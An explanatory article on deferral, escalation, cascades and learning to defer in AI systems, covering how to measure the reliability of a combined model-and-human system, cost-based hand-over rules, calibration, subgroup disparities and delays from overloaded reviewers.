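# Deferral and Escalation in AI Systems: How to Assure the Reliability of the Whole

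## Deferral and escalation, and why systems use them

Deferral is the practice of letting an automated system decide some cases and leaving the rest to another model or a person. Escalation is deferral to a stronger model or to a person with more knowledge or authority, and it can also happen partway through a task. A social network defers when its software removes obvious hate speech and sends doubtful posts to human moderators. A question-answering service escalates when it tries a small, cheap language model first and calls a large, expensive one only if the first answer looks weak. The idea is about seventy years old, but language models have made it common because they differ so much in price and ability that sending every case to the same one is often wasteful.

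### The parts of a deferring system

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of joint human and machine decisions, uses the running example of an online forum that must decide which messages need moderation. The first stage, here a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories), labels each message "flag" or "leave alone" and gives a confidence score, a number for how likely the label is to be right. The deferral rule compares this score with a threshold that the operator has set in advance, say 0.85. A message with a score of 0.71 would fall below the threshold and go to the receiver, in this case a moderator. If the score were 0.93, the classifier's answer would stand and no person would see the message.

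The score can come from several sources. Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each, so one score that takes little compute is the lowest probability of any token in the answer. Another is the output of a second, smaller model trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. An operator can also ask the model how confident it is, but *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) reports a comparison of eight methods in which self-stated confidence corresponded poorly to correctness.

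These scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers scored 0.80 are right, and likewise at other levels. Many scores are not calibrated, and an operator who sets a threshold of 0.85 on one of them can't infer from that number how accurate the answers above it will be.

Raising the threshold sends more messages to moderators. This lowers coverage, the share of all cases that the automated stages answer themselves, and usually lowers the error rate among those answers. Punzi and colleagues point out that a classifier that rejects everything never makes a mistake but is useless, while one that never rejects anything gets no benefit from having the option. A design also needs a fallback for cases that no stage accepts, which can be a refusal, a waiting list, or a last stage that must answer whatever its score.

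### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is abstention, in which the stage gives no answer and the design does not specify who, if anyone, takes over. A moderation model might abstain on messages with sarcasm or humour, where it is prone to err, and a moderator might look at them later. The classic rule for abstaining needs only one number, the penalty for abstaining relative to that for an error. If an error has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of 0.2, the expected penalty for answering equals the chance of being wrong, so the system should answer only when that chance is below 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two labels. With these penalties, the system picks the first label when its probability is above 0.8, picks the second when the first label's probability is below 0.2, and abstains in between.

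In routing, a separate component called the router chooses a model from the question alone, before any model has written an answer. One example in the survey by Moslem and Kelleher is RouteLLM, which picks between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. It estimates the probability that the strong model's answer to the question would beat the weak model's. Its developers trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and on comparisons labelled by another language model. Routing saves time and money because only the chosen model runs, but the router has to predict how well a model will do without seeing any of its output.

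A cascade is a fixed sequence of stages, each of which either answers a case or passes it to the next. According to *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026), a cascade differs from routing in that it evaluates the cheaper model's output before escalating or stopping.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes a cascade that classified financial news headlines by the trend in the gold price, as up, down, neutral or none. Every headline went first to GPT-J, a small model. DistilBERT, an even smaller model, scored the answer, and the cascade accepted it if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise the headline went to J1-L, whose answer needed a score of only 0.37. The remaining headlines went to GPT-4, whose answer was always accepted. An optimiser chose the thresholds and the order of the models to get the most accuracy from a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, so the thresholds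 were not picked as levels of trust. The cascade was 80% cheaper than GPT-4 alone and 1.5% more accurate.

When a system defers to a person, the designer cannot tune that person's performance. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, write the output of such a system as (1 − s)M + sD, where M is the model's prediction, D is the outside decision-maker's prediction, and s is 0 when the model answers and 1 when it passes. They describe a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass a patient to a doctor who runs further tests. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer those cases despite its uncertainty and pass more often on the illnesses the doctor knows well. The example is hypothetical, and the paper's experiments used simulated decision-makers, but the example shows that a model's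 low confidence alone does not justify passing a case on.

Production systems rarely use only one arrangement. CRE-Router, which Moslem and Kelleher describe, combines routing with a cascade. It first groups incoming questions by similarity and sends each group to the most cost-effective model for it. It then estimates the quality of each answer and escalates the question to a stronger model if the answer is poor.

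### Why operators use them

Cost is the best-documented reason for using deferral and escalation. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) ran eight language models on five benchmarks and priced each question at the public rates of May 2026. Llama 3.1-8B was the cheapest model on all five.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1-8B, correct | Most accurate model, correct | Its cost per question, as a multiple of Llama 3.1-8B's |
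|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice across subjects) | 55.4% | GPT-oss-20B, 84.3% | 6.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.9% | Llama 3.3-70B, 83.0% | 9.1 |
| MATH (harder levels) | 14.5% | DeepSeek-V3, 81.8% | 23.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 4.4% | GPT-4o, 38.2% | 50.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.9% | GPT-oss-20B, 70.0% | 5.5 |

For the mathematics questions, this works out to about $60 per million with the cheapest model and $1,400 with the best, DeepSeek-V3. A cascade of the two runs the cheapest model on every question and DeepSeek-V3 only on those it escalates. If 40% of the questions are escalated, and they cost no more than average to answer, the total is about $620 per million. The cascade costs less than using DeepSeek-V3 for every question until about 96% of questions are escalated.

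Bouchard also compared accuracy at equal budgets. Two-model cascades beat the best single model available at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the confidence score. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Most of the eight models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact ratios will already have changed. All the tasks also had answers that a grader could mark right or wrong, unlike much of the work people give language models.

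Experts cost even more, but the literature tends to assume the difference. In *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, Hou, Park and colleagues (2025) assume that a human answer costs far more than any model's, and they call sending every question to experts economically unviable. That is surely right for a busy help desk, though they do not measure the difference in cost.

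A second reason is that models have uneven abilities, which price does not reliably predict. Four different models lead the five benchmarks in the table. GPT-4o had the highest prices per token of the eight models but came first on only one benchmark, while GPT-oss-20B, one of the cheapest, came first on two. Ability also varies from case to case. Chen and colleagues found that on about 6% of the gold headlines GPT-4 gave a wrong answer where a much cheaper model gave the right one. Because of these differences, a cascade can be more accurate than its strongest member. But escalation helps only when the first answer is wrong and the receiver's is right, and it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one at extra expense.

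Some errors are also very hard or impossible to undo, which makes deferral worthwhile in more cases. If the penalty for deferring stays at 0.2 but the penalty for an error rises from 1 to 10, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 0.02, assuming the receiver gets the deferred cases right. The required probability of a correct answer therefore rises from 0.8 to 0.98, and many more cases go to the receiver. Hou and colleagues give the example of telecom networks, where a wrong configuration can cause outages and financial losses. They offer this as motivation and do not measure it. They tested their system on benchmark questions rather than on a live network, so their results do not show how many outages deferral would prevent.

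Finally, a person may have to be in charge regardless of accuracy. Punzi and colleagues note that several legislatures already penalise or discourage automated decisions that discriminate or that nobody can explain, and that people are better placed than models to judge context. In their moderation example, the guidelines are vague and change often, and a message may refer to an event outside the platform. Customers also want control over which cases go where. Arch-Router, a 2025 system in the survey by Moslem and Kelleher, lets users define policies, for instance that legal summaries go to one model and requests for code to another, and change them without retraining the router. This is evidence that customers want a say in the routing, but weaker evidence that they want cases sent to a human, because Arch-Router chooses only among models.

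### A short history

Abstention came first. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, which worn type or electrical noise could make unclear. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss; an alternative version fixed the share of rejections and minimised the errors. Sixty years later, Madras and colleagues replaced the constant penalty that earlier methods applied to every case the model passed on. Their approach, which they named learning to defer, instead counts the error that the actual receiver makes on that case. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the receiver's expected error is the same for every case. Cascades of simpler predictive models already existed when Chen and colleagues applied the design to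 commercial language models in 2023, at a time when fees for different models could differ by a factor of about a hundred. Their best-known figure, a saving of up to 98% at GPT-4's level of performance, comes from a narrow task of classifying headlines about gold, with four possible answers.

### The assurance question

The operator of that headline cascade could have test reports on the accuracy of GPT-J, J1-L and GPT-4 on headlines, and on how well DistilBERT separates right answers from wrong ones, yet a user would learn little from them. GPT-J's accuracy on all headlines differs from its accuracy on the ones it keeps. GPT-4 receives only the headlines that the other two models failed to settle, which are probably harder than average, so its overall accuracy may overstate how well it does on them. If the operator moves the first threshold, GPT-J's accuracy on the headlines it keeps and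 GPT-4's accuracy on those it receives both change, even though the models are the same. Bouchard includes this effect in the mathematics of cascades, where a threshold changes both which questions reach each stage and how difficult those questions are.

Madras and colleagues concluded early on that developers should train and evaluate the whole pipeline rather than the model alone. This is difficult when the last stage is a busy doctor, or when future cases differ from those in the test. Each part may have passed its own test, but users rely on the combined system, so someone has to specify what evidence would justify that reliance.

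## What it means for the combined system to be reliable

To judge whether a deferring system is reliable, an operator first has to decide which errors to count and what to divide them by. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, a model accepts 800 and gets 16 of them wrong. The other 200 go to a human reviewer who gets 5% of cases wrong in general, but 30 of these (15%) because they are harder than average.

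| Measure | Errors counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | Wrong answers the model accepts: 16 | Cases the model accepts: 800 | 2.0% |
| Accepted-error risk | Wrong answers the model accepts: 16 | All cases: 1,000 | 1.6% |
| System risk | All wrong results: 46 | All cases: 1,000 | 4.6% |

Selective risk is the right figure for a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) explain in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that it gives the chance that this prediction is a "silent" failure, one that the confidence score did not catch. To judge the system in general, they divide by all cases instead of only the accepted ones, because nobody knows in advance which cases the model will accept. They call the result generalized risk, which is the same as accepted-error risk. They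 compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six data sets. Replacing a summary of selective risk with a summary of accepted-error risk substantially changed the rankings of these methods on five of the six.

Unlike these two measures, system risk includes the reviewer's errors. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses it as the target, under the name "system error". It is also the measure that matters most to the people a system makes decisions about, since they usually have no say in whether a model or a person handles their case.

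Accepted-error risk can even rank two systems in the wrong order. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested cascades of three language models on 300 MMLU questions. If no stage accepts a question, their cascade gives its most confident answer, and errors in these fallback answers do not count towards accepted-error risk. One variant had the lowest accepted-error risk of the eight methods compared, at 9.3%, against 11.7% for the largest model alone. But the variant gave 40 wrong answers, including 12 that no stage had accepted, while the largest model gave 35, so the variant's final accuracy was lower (86.7% against 88.3%). It cost about half as much, so it may still be a sensible choice despite making more errors. Sun and colleagues report both accepted-error risk and final accuracy, but their guarantee does not cover fallback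 answers, and they leave extending it to future work.

### Adding up the stages

Each case gets its final decision in exactly one place, so system risk is a sum with one term for every stage and one for the fallback:

system risk = sum of P(a case reaches the stage, the stage decides it, and the decision is wrong)

Each term is the share of cases that reach a stage, multiplied by the share of those that the stage decides and by its error rate on the cases it decides. In the example, the model's term is 1 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 and the reviewer's is 0.2 × 1 × 0.15 = 0.030, for a total of 0.046. The sum holds even if the stages' errors are not independent. Sun and colleagues use the same sum for accepted errors to see how much each stage contributes. A stage that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong has a 20% error rate on the answers it accepts but adds only two percentage points to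 the total.

Component figures mislead because of the error rate used in each term. Someone with only the test reports would add the model's 16 errors to the 10 expected from the reviewer (5% of 200 cases) and predict 26 errors, but the system makes 46. Both reports can be accurate, but the reviewer's 5% error rate, like GPT-4's overall accuracy in the headline cascade, does not apply to the cases that are passed on.

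The reviewer working alone would have made 50 errors, 30 of them on the 200 hard cases and therefore 20 on the 800 that the model accepts. The model makes 16 errors on those 800, so the system makes only four fewer errors than the reviewer alone, assuming that the reviewer does as well on hard cases when seeing nothing else as when seeing a mix. An operator who trusted the component figures would expect errors to fall by almost half, but they would fall by 8%. The system also saves the reviewer from checking 800 cases, which may well be the better reason to use it.

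To compare the system with the model alone, we also need the error rate the model would have had on the cases it deferred. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of deferral as the human's accuracy on the deferred cases minus the accuracy the model would have had on them. If the human gets 30 of the 200 deferred cases wrong and the model would have got 60 wrong, the effect is 15 percentage points. Accuracy over all 1,000 cases rises by only 3 percentage points because the human decides only a fifth of them.

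In Palomba and colleagues' experiments on hate speech, deferring a tenth of the cases raised accuracy on those cases by about 30 points, or roughly 3 points overall. But in galaxy classification, where the model was better than the human, deferral lowered accuracy whenever coverage was below 70%. At coverages of 80% and 90%, the estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

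### Lowering selective risk by deferring more

A designer who reports only selective risk can usually improve it by raising the threshold. Suppose the model now accepts 700 cases instead of 800, and it had made 6 of its 16 errors on the 100 cases it now defers. The effect on system risk depends on how well the reviewer handles those 100 cases.

| Cases the model accepts | Model's errors | Selective risk | Accepted-error risk | Reviewer's errors | System risk |
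|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 30 of 200 | 4.6% |
| 700, reviewer gets 6 of the extra 100 wrong | 10 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 36 of 300 | 4.6% |
| 700, reviewer gets 9 of the extra 100 wrong | 10 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 39 of 300 | 4.9% |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% |

In both middle rows, selective risk falls by more than a quarter, yet system risk stays the same in one and rises in the other. In the last row, the model accepts no cases, so the system is as reliable as the reviewer. Moving a batch of cases to the reviewer lowers system risk only if the reviewer makes fewer errors on that batch than the model would.

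Palomba and colleagues describe a way to check this on a system where nobody recorded the model's answers on deferred cases. It compares the human's accuracy on cases just inside the deferral threshold with the model's accuracy on cases just outside it, assuming that cases this close to the threshold are alike. On synthetic data, the human was about 36 points less accurate than the model at the threshold at 20% coverage, so the system was deferring too much. At 60% coverage, the human was about 49 points more accurate, so it was deferring too little. The system's accuracy peaked between 40% and 50% coverage, as it should if the method works. On real data, most of the differences were not statistically significant, perhaps because the test sets were small. An operator would probably need many labelled cases near the threshold to get a useful answer.

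### Errors of unequal harm

All of these figures count every error equally, but some errors are often worse than others. In content moderation, leaving a threat online can do far more damage than removing a harmless joke. Suppose a wrong removal has a weight of 1 and a harmful post left up has a weight of 10. If the model's 16 errors are all harmful posts left up and the reviewer's 30 are all wrong removals, the total weighted harm is 160 + 30 = 190. If it is the other way round, system risk is still 4.6%, but the total weighted harm is 16 + 300 = 316.

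The decomposition can account for unequal harm if each term holds the expected harm from the errors instead of their probability. Mozannar and colleagues' formula includes optional penalties for errors by the model and by the human, which can vary from case to case, but they mostly leave the penalties out and minimise the plain error rate. Traub and colleagues observe that research on selective classification commonly does the same, though accuracy is a poor measure for many applications, such as those where one category is much rarer than another. If 1% of posts are harmful, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Published error rates are therefore a poor guide to harm unless they separate the kinds of error. Even then, someone has to choose how much weight to give each kind, because test data cannot determine the weights.

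### Delay as a failure

Deferring a case can also do harm even if the reviewer decides it correctly, because the decision may come too late. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or four million posts per reviewer per month. In their model, deferred posts wait in a queue, and each one lengthens the wait for those behind it. A harmful post left up, or a harmless one taken down, adds to the loss in every period until a reviewer corrects the decision or people stop viewing the post.

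On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the reply. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

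Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area, and they logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that some of these stops came from ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. San Francisco's own filing reports three events in which autonomous vehicles directly affected the fire department's response, and long waits for its 911 dispatchers. A count of wrong decisions would leave out these stops and delays, because a car waiting for permission has not yet made a decision.

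One remedy is to set a deadline and count a late result as a failure. If 20 of the reviewer's 200 decisions in the example arrive too late, and 3 of those were already counted as wrong, failures rise from 46 to 63. The test then has to include busy periods. Mozannar and colleagues allow for the reviewer's limited time by capping the share of cases the model may defer, but a cap on the average share gives little protection when requests arrive all at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. That should shorten the queue, but the cars will make more crossings without a human check, so Waymo needs to watch for errors the checks would have caught.

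The delay may also affect people whose cases the model never handled. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates a radiology department where software moves scans with suspected urgent conditions to the front of the queue. Patients with those conditions can have their scans read sooner, but patients with a condition that none of the software looks for may wait longer. An evaluation limited to the targeted patients would not measure this longer wait.

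### When "correct" means the majority opinion

A panel of people often decides which of the 1,000 answers are wrong. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays, where the "true" label may be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the human in the system is a single radiologist outside that panel. An error then means a disagreement with the panel. Suppose the panel split two to one on 40 of the 200 deferred cases. If the reviewer sides with the minority a third of the time, as the panel members did, about 13 of the reviewer's 30 errors come from those splits. Some of these may be real mistakes, but others may be cases on which competent people differ, and a system that defers doubtful cases will send the reviewer many such cases.

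A later test or the course of the illness can sometimes show who read an X-ray correctly. No such test exists for whether a joke is hateful, so system risk in that case measures agreement with a particular group of annotators. That measure can still be useful if the operator names the group and reports how often its members disagreed with each other.

A worse choice is to treat the reviewer's decision as the truth, which is convenient because a working system already records it. The reviewer's error rate is then zero by definition, and the measured system risk in the example drops from 4.6% to 1.6% without any change in the decisions. Lykouris and Weng assume in their model that reviewers see a post's true harm. This assumption is reasonable for studying queues, but it would hide most of the errors in an evaluation of the whole system.

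### Subgroups

An average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases belong to one group of patients. The model accepts 80 of them and gets 8 wrong, and the reviewer gets 3 of the other 20 wrong. The system risk is then 11% for this group and 3.9% for everyone else, while the overall figure is still 4.6%.

Deferral does not necessarily narrow such gaps. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five data sets in which a misleading cue usually goes along with the right answer. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It can then miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may still need a diagnosis.

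Average accuracy on the accepted cases improved on all five data sets as the models abstained more, but the worst-off groups did much less well. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because the model tended to be more confident on that group's cases when it was wrong than when it was right. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model went from answering everything to answering half, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. Jones and colleagues also compared the models with a hypothetical system that makes the same number of right and wrong predictions but spreads them over cases without regard to group. The real models did worse for the worst group than this system did.

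These results measure selective accuracy and do not account for whoever reviews the deferred cases. A good reviewer could offset some of the harm, but only on deferred cases, and the model does not defer its confident errors. Training can help more. When Jones and colleagues used a training method that brings groups to similar accuracy before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. The method requires group labels for the training examples, which developers often lack.

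Palomba and colleagues included the human in their chest X-ray experiment. When the system deferred a fifth of cases, deferral raised accuracy on male patients' deferred cases by about 26 points. The gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant at any deferral rate. They conclude that deferral benefits men but not women. That goes a little further than the evidence, because a non-significant gain may still be real, and the comparison that matters is between the two effects.

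Mozannar and colleagues show how to require equal system error across groups when training the model and the deferral rule together. A designer could meet that requirement by making the better-served group worse off, so each group's error rate needs to be reported along with the gap between groups. Estimating these rates precisely takes a lot of data. In the example, the 11% error rate comes from 11 errors among 100 patients, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 19%.

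## When a system should hand a case on

### The cost rule

An automated stage that has an answer can act on it or hand the case on. Suppose a wrong action costs c_w, a hand-over costs a smaller amount c_l, and a right action costs nothing. If the stage is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average and handing on costs c_l. The stage should therefore hand on when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which is the same as

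p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If an error is four times as bad as a hand-over, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Measured in hand-overs, the expected loss from acting on a case with p = 0.70 is 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, which is more than the loss of 1 from handing it on, so the stage should hand it on. At p = 0.80, the expected loss from acting is only 0.8, so the stage should act. Only the ratio matters, so an operator who cannot put a monetary value on a wrongly removed post can instead estimate how many reviews would be worth doing to prevent one.

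This is the classic rule for abstaining, with a penalty for handing over in place of the penalty for giving no answer. It is optimal if the score is calibrated, every hand-over carries the same penalty and the receiver is always right. Real systems usually violate all three conditions, and the receiver's errors change the rule the most.

### When hand-overs differ in cost

The assumption of a constant cost is the easiest to drop, because each case can have its own ratio. Suppose an error costs 4, and a moderator's check costs 0.5 for a short comment and 2 for a long thread. The threshold is then 87.5% for the comment and 50% for the thread.

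Operators often limit hand-overs, for example to 20% of all messages, instead of setting a penalty for each one. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, show that under mild assumptions any such limit is equivalent to a fixed penalty per hand-over. The rule that makes the fewest errors within the limit also minimises errors plus the total penalty. An operator can find this penalty by raising it until hand-overs fall to 20%. If the penalty implies that an error is only four times as bad as a hand-over, but the operator thinks fifty times is more accurate, the operator has too few moderators. The equivalence holds only for the average share of cases handed over, so it leaves out the effect of queues in busy hours.

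### When the score is off

Suppose a score is always 10 points too high. With a threshold of 75%, the stage acts on every case whose true probability of being right is between 65% and 75%, instead of handing it on. At 70%, the expected cost is 1.2 instead of 1. If the score is 10 points too low, the stage hands on every case between 75% and 85%, and at 80% the expected cost is 1 instead of 0.8. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the general result that a constant bias moves the effective threshold by the same amount and that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction.

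An operator can easily correct a constant bias by measuring it on labelled cases and moving the threshold. A bias that differs between kinds of cases is harder to correct, because no single threshold works for all of them.

Even a calibrated score may be too coarse for the rule. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. Within each group, the stated probability must match the average probability that the model is right. If all cases are in one group, a model that is right 80% of the time can give every case a score of 0.80 and count as calibrated. If each case is its own group, the score must equal the true probability for that case.

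Suppose 100 cases all score 0.80, but the stage is right with probability 0.95 on half of them and 0.65 on the other half. If one error is as bad as four hand-overs, the rule has the stage act on all 100, and the expected loss, measured in hand-overs, is 100 × 0.20 × 4 = 80. If the scores differed between the two halves to match these probabilities, the stage would act on the easy half, losing 10, and hand on the hard half, losing 50, for a total of 60. A plot of stated confidence against accuracy would look perfect in both situations.

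### What language models do by default

Many systems that use language models have no explicit threshold. The model itself chooses whether to act or to ask a person, and an agent makes that choice at each step of a task. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight models from four families make this choice. The tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

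Each test was a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model received a scenario and usually a signal of how predictable such scenarios are, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It gave a one-sentence reason and a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the escalation rate at each level of accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses an escalation rate of 50%.

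These thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. Models from the same developer differed widely. Qwen3.5-9B had a threshold of 56% and a larger model in the same family had 81%, while GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had 91%. By the cost rule, a threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as a hand-over, and 91% is right if it costs about eleven times as much. The basic prompt did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is a mistake in itself. But an operator who swaps one model for another could change the assumed cost of an error fivefold without noticing.

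To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy signal and looked up which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this indirect measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), where a condition is a group of similar scenarios. GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with an inferred self-estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%. But its self-estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one comment condition, and moving a threshold cannot fix this kind of bias.

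They then tried to get two models to follow the 75% threshold by stating in the prompt that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, allowing more reasoning, or doing both. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the cost rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
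| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs by itself improved GPT-5-mini by 11 points and had little or no effect on Qwen3.5-9B, though the paper's introduction says it has no effect. The runs with more reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less certain. Even with the best combination, one in eight of GPT-5-mini's decisions was on the wrong side of the threshold.

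Fine-tuning (further training on examples) appeared to solve the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that show how to take the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model made the right decision in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

However, the prompt still gave the model the accuracy. Without that figure, the share of right decisions fell to about 84%, because the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. An invented figure does little harm when an error is fifty times as bad as a hand-over, since the threshold is then 98% and any number in that range leads to escalation. When an error is only four times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the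 time. So the training taught the model to apply the cost rule to a probability that someone else supplies, but not to estimate that probability, which is the harder part in most deployments.

The experiment also treats the person who receives an escalated case as always right, because it defines the correct answer to each scenario as the recorded human decision.

### When the receiver can be wrong

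Let p₁ be the chance that the stage is right on a case and p₂ the chance that the receiver is. Acting still costs (1 − p₁) × c_w, but handing on now costs c_l + (1 − p₂) × c_w, because the receiver may also make an error. Handing on is cheaper when

p₂ − p₁ > c_l/c_w

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rule for a cascade of two models. The cost rule is the special case where p₂ is always 1.

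If the stage is 60% likely to be right on a case and the receiver 55%, the stage would still hand the case on under the cost rule, because 60% is below the 75% threshold. When each error counts as much as four hand-overs, the expected loss is 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 for acting and 1 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.8 for handing on. Handing on would be worse even if the hand-over itself added no loss, because the receiver is less likely to be right.

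Since p₂ cannot exceed 1, any case that meets the new condition also meets the cost rule. If the costs and probabilities are correct, assuming a perfect receiver can therefore lead to too many hand-overs but never too few.

A threshold on the stage's confidence can still be the best rule if the receiver is imperfect but equally good on every case. Suppose the receiver has a 90% chance of being right on each case, and one error is as bad as four hand-overs. The stage should then hand on cases when its confidence is below 65%, instead of the 75% that would apply with a perfect receiver. More generally, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence is enough whenever sorting the cases by p₁, the stage's chance of being right, gives the same order as sorting them by p₁ − p₂, where p₂ is the receiver's chance of being right. This probably explains why a confidence threshold so often works well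 between two general-purpose models, where the larger one tends to help most on the cases the smaller one finds hard.

They also built three image-recognition cascades in which a confidence threshold works badly. In one, the second model was a specialist trained on every available picture of dogs but few other pictures. The threshold sent it any image on which the first model had low confidence, including many non-dogs, on which the specialist was less accurate than the first model. In another, some categories had random labels, so the threshold handed on images that neither model could get right. In the third, the data shifted between training and use. Some categories had 500 training images and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger second model was more accurate on the rare categories, but the smaller first model's confidence did not reflect that advantage.

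In all three settings, a learned rule did better at the same rate of hand-overs. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the first model's output how much the second would improve on it, because running the second model every time would defeat the purpose of the cascade. The gains disappeared when both models were generalists. When the specialist had seen 8% of the non-dog images, the learned rule fitted its training data but failed on new images. An operator should therefore compare a learned rule with a plain threshold on new cases before switching to it. The experiments all used image models, and Jitkrittum and colleagues leave language models to later work.

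### Learning to defer

A cascade of purchased models can change only its rule for handing on. A developer who trains the first stage can also shape it around the receiver, so that it becomes good at the cases the receiver finds difficult. This is the idea behind learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier h and a rule r together to minimise

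L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

This formula makes system risk the training target. In it, x is the case, y is the right answer and m is the expert's answer. The rule r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the classifier decides. Each expression 1{…} is 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases.

The best classifier for this loss picks the most probable label. The best rule hands the case on when that label's probability is no higher than the chance that the expert is right on such a case. This rule applies when the expert can be wrong and handing a case on carries no penalty. Developers can add a penalty to the second term of the loss.

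Neural networks learn through gradual adjustments, which don't work with a count of errors because the count changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute that treats "hand on" as one more label. A network with ten categories gets an eleventh output. For each training example, the network is rewarded for putting probability on the right label and, if the expert got that example right, also on "hand on". They prove that with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, this substitute leads to the best classifier and the best rule for handing cases on.

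The alternative is to train a classifier to be as accurate as possible over all cases, separately estimate when the expert is right, and then compare the two. This can fail when the classifier is simple. Suppose there are two groups of patients and the expert is always right about the larger one. A classifier that can draw only a straight boundary may fit neither group when trained on both. With joint training, it can ignore the larger group, which the expert handles, and fit the smaller one.

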